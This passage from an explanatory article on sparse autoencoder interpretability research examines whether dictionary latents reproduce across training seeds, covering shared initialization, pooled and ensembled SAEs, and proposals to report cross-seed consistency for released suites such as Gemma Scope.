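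| SAE | Distance, pictures | Variance explained, pictures | Distance, Pythia | Variance explained, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57% | 0.200 | 94% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54% | 0.170 | 76% |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 57% | 0.112 | 91% |

The shared start alone gave closer agreement than the full archetypal method, and the archetypal constraint made reconstruction worse.

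Brzozowski and Chung use these results to distinguish stability from stabilization. Two runs are stable if their dictionaries agree at the end of training, and they stabilize if their dictionaries start out different and become more alike during training. Only stabilization is evidence that the data lead the runs towards a common solution. The first two Pythia results in the table show the difference. The archetypal runs ended slightly closer together than the ordinary runs, but they had started at a distance of zero and drifted apart. The ordinary runs had started far apart and converged.

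The researchers also trained archetypal SAEs from random starts in two runs and measured how far each latent was from its nearest neighbour in the other run. The average distance fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. Ordinary TopK SAEs reached about 0.17, so the archetypal constraint seems to have slowed convergence.

Cosines can also exaggerate agreement when all the vectors share a large common component. Brzozowski and Chung corrected for this by subtracting the mean activation before running the comparisons above. On Pythia, this reduced the average cosine between cluster centres from 0.36 to almost zero.

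Their evidence comes from one layer of a small language model and one class of pictures. They didn't search for better settings, and they developed aligned training, a competing method. Still, the comparison with a shared start is simple, and its result is hard to explain away. Gerasimov and colleagues separately report that they couldn't get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on text.

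The distinction applies to any suite trained from one seed, such as Gemma Scope, where latents may match because they started from the same vectors. This effect can be large. When Wang and colleagues trained ordered SAEs on two different text collections from the same seed, the matched latents had almost identical ranks and an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. Wang and colleagues suspect that latents later in the ordering had barely moved from their starting vectors.

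To show stabilization, a developer would have to train at least two runs from different seeds and save their dictionaries at intervals. Publishing the starting weights would be an easier, partial check, because users could see how far a latent had moved during training. If two matched latents are still close to the same starting vector, users can infer little about the language model from their similarity.

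A shared starting point can still be a useful convention. It would let several laboratories train dictionaries with roughly matching latents, and in Brzozowski and Chung's test it made reconstruction only slightly worse. But the laboratories couldn't then cite the match as independent confirmation.

### Building one dictionary from several runs

Gerasimov and colleagues select latents after training, without changing the training method. They pool the latents of several SAEs trained from different seeds and remove near-duplicates by going through them one by one, keeping a latent only if its decoder cosine similarity with every latent already kept is below 0.7. For each remaining latent, they calculate the share of source SAEs that contain a match. They use the 16,384 latents with the highest shares as the starting point for a new SAE, which they train briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

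The new SAE reconstructed GPT-2's activations almost as well as an ordinary one. For comparison, Gerasimov and colleagues built another from the latents that recurred least. After the same brief training, it did worse than an SAE that started from random weights.

They also compared the SAE built from recurring latents with an ordinary TopK SAE on four tests from *SAEBench*. The first measures how well a single latent predicts a known property of text, and the second scores automatically generated labels for latents. The other two ablate the latents for one concept and check whether this affects only that concept.

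| Test | Ordinary SAE | Pooled SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a property from one latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Automatic labels | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing a misleading correlation (20 latents) | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Changing one concept without affecting others (20 latents) | 0.107 | 0.090 |

The pooled SAE did slightly better on the first two tests and slightly worse on the others, so the gain in stability did not make it much worse on these measures. Four SAEs were enough to fill most of the new dictionary with latents that recur often. Each source SAE needs a full training run, here on a billion tokens, so the method takes about four times as much compute as training one SAE, and the final training adds almost nothing to that.

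Some instability returned during that final training. In one run, every selected latent started with a reappearance probability of about 0.3 or higher, but some then moved towards directions that recur less often. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that these directions help with reconstruction and aren't just noise.

Selecting for recurrence also removes latents that only one run found, such as the one for Supreme Court citations. This could be a serious loss for an auditor looking for rare behaviour. A developer could avoid it by publishing the rejected latents in a second file, with a note on how often each appeared.

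*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) combines SAEs without removing anything. Its naive bagging method averages the reconstructions of eight SAEs that differ only in their starting weights. This is equivalent to putting the eight dictionaries side by side and dividing every activation by eight. Its boosting method trains each new SAE to reconstruct what the previous ones missed.

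On Gemma 2 2B, a single SAE with as many latents as all eight SAEs combined explained 94.8 percent of the variance, while bagging explained 97.4 percent and boosting 99.5 percent. The stability scores were 0.27 for the single SAE, 0.63 for bagging and 0.58 for boosting.

A bagged ensemble can get a much higher stability score than a single SAE even if its individual latents are no more reproducible. The score is the average, over all latents, of each latent's highest cosine similarity with any latent in four other runs. Each bagging run contains eight SAEs, so a latent in a bagged ensemble is compared with 32 other SAEs instead of four. A latent that appears in one SAE in ten has a 34 percent chance of appearing in at least one of four SAEs and a 97 percent chance of appearing in at least one of 32.

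The duplicates also make ablation less effective. Gadgil and colleagues ablated the 20 latents most related to gender to try to remove gender information from a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses. On a scale where 1 means complete success, bagging scored 0.021, the single large SAE 0.047 and boosting 0.066. They suggest that the bagged dictionary had more than 20 similar latents for gender, so the ablation missed some. Gerasimov and colleagues' method avoids this by removing near-duplicates first.

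### Seeds and scores in a released suite

Training every SAE in a suite again with a second seed would double the training compute. For Gemma Scope, this would mean more than 2,000 additional SAEs. A developer could instead retrain only the SAEs that researchers use most. Training the canonical SAE of width 16 thousand with one extra seed at each site and layer of Gemma 2 2B would take 78 runs, less than 4 percent of the number needed for the whole suite. The developer could also reuse the stored activations.

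Training one more SAE is manageable for an outside group. One with 131 thousand latents takes about a day to train on Google DeepMind's hardware, plus the work of collecting the activations. A much shorter run could be misleading, because undertrained SAEs match others poorly even when the original latent is reproducible. Users could skip this work for the few settings that Gemma Scope 2's extra seeds would cover.

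With SAEs trained from several seeds, a feature browser could show how often each latent reappears, such as "found in three of four other runs", and link to the matches. Even one extra run would help. At the rates in Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, a latent with a match in one extra run would have about a two in three chance of being stable, meaning that it reappears in at least 95 percent of runs. A latent without a match would have at most about a 10 percent chance. These figures come from TopK SAEs on GPT-2, so a browser would need separate figures for each suite.

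Along with the score, the developer should report how they matched the two latents. A score based only on decoder cosine similarity is more informative about steering than about ablation. Adding the correlation between the two latents' activations would cover both, and the developer could calculate it from the same text that supplies the latent's examples.

If no single latent has a good match, a researcher may still be able to state the result in terms of a subspace, the set of all directions that a group of latents can form together. In the three-dimensional example, ablating the first latent of dictionary A changes the activation $(2, 2, 1)$ to $(0, 2, 1)$, while ablating the first latent of dictionary B gives about $(2.4, 1.1, 0.1)$. Removing the space spanned by all three latents of either dictionary gives $(0, 0, 0)$. A claim about that space, unlike a claim about either latent, would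 hold for both dictionaries.

It is hard to find a subspace small enough to be meaningful. Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable latents occupy similar subspaces in different runs, but those subspaces have hundreds of dimensions, and removing a whole subspace would disrupt far more than a single behaviour. A researcher would need to show that a much smaller subspace has the claimed effect, that a random subspace of the same size does not, and that latents from another seed lead to nearly the same subspace. The subspace would also be harder to label than a single latent, since it has no list of top examples.

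### Whether consistency should be a standard measure

Song and colleagues want developers to report agreement between runs whenever they propose a new kind of SAE, compare existing ones or release a suite. They find that two or three runs are enough for a stable average. Reconstruction error can't replace this measure, because it keeps falling as the limit on active latents rises, while agreement gets worse if the limit is too low or too high.

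Their results on Gemma 2 2B varied with the SAE training method. With 65 thousand latents, the average cosine similarity between matched latents was 0.79 for TopK, 0.74 for JumpReLU and 0.58 for Matryoshka SAEs. Gemma Scope 2 combines JumpReLU with Matryoshka training, so none of these figures applies to it directly, but its extra seeds would allow the same measurement.

An earlier version of the paper gives two practical reasons why agreement between dictionaries matters. Labelling a dictionary takes a lot of work, and researchers can reuse the labels if its latents have reliable matches in the next dictionary. Agreement also matters when a company publishes a dictionary but keeps the data behind it private. Outsiders can't check the labels against those data, but Song and colleagues argue that outsiders have more reason to trust a latent that appears in several runs.

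The opposing view is that an SAE is a practical tool and only has to work on the task at hand. This is convincing when the task has its own test, as in the Tulu 3 case, where new prompts confirmed the finding and a second dictionary would have added little. Song and colleagues partly agree. They say that longer training or a wider search for settings may be a better use of the budget for a single applied project with a fixed kind of SAE, but that the researchers should then report the missing comparison as a limitation.

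A tool that works with a dictionary trained from one seed may work less well with a dictionary trained from another, as in Kendiukhov's steering experiment on a galaxy model. Even someone who cares only about the task needs to know about this variation, and can measure it by repeating the whole procedure with each dictionary, without matching any latents. For practical uses, the range of task scores across seeds is probably more informative than the average cosine similarity between matched latents.

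Some critics also worry that work on stable latents will distract from understanding circuits, which they consider more important. Song and colleagues reply that a circuit is hard to verify if its parts change from run to run. Li's experiments partly support both sides, since matching combinations of latents between seeds preserved much more of a graph than matching single latents, but still lost a large part of it. Others expect the field to move towards more consistent methods without a new reporting standard. Song and colleagues doubt this because many papers don't report inconsistency.
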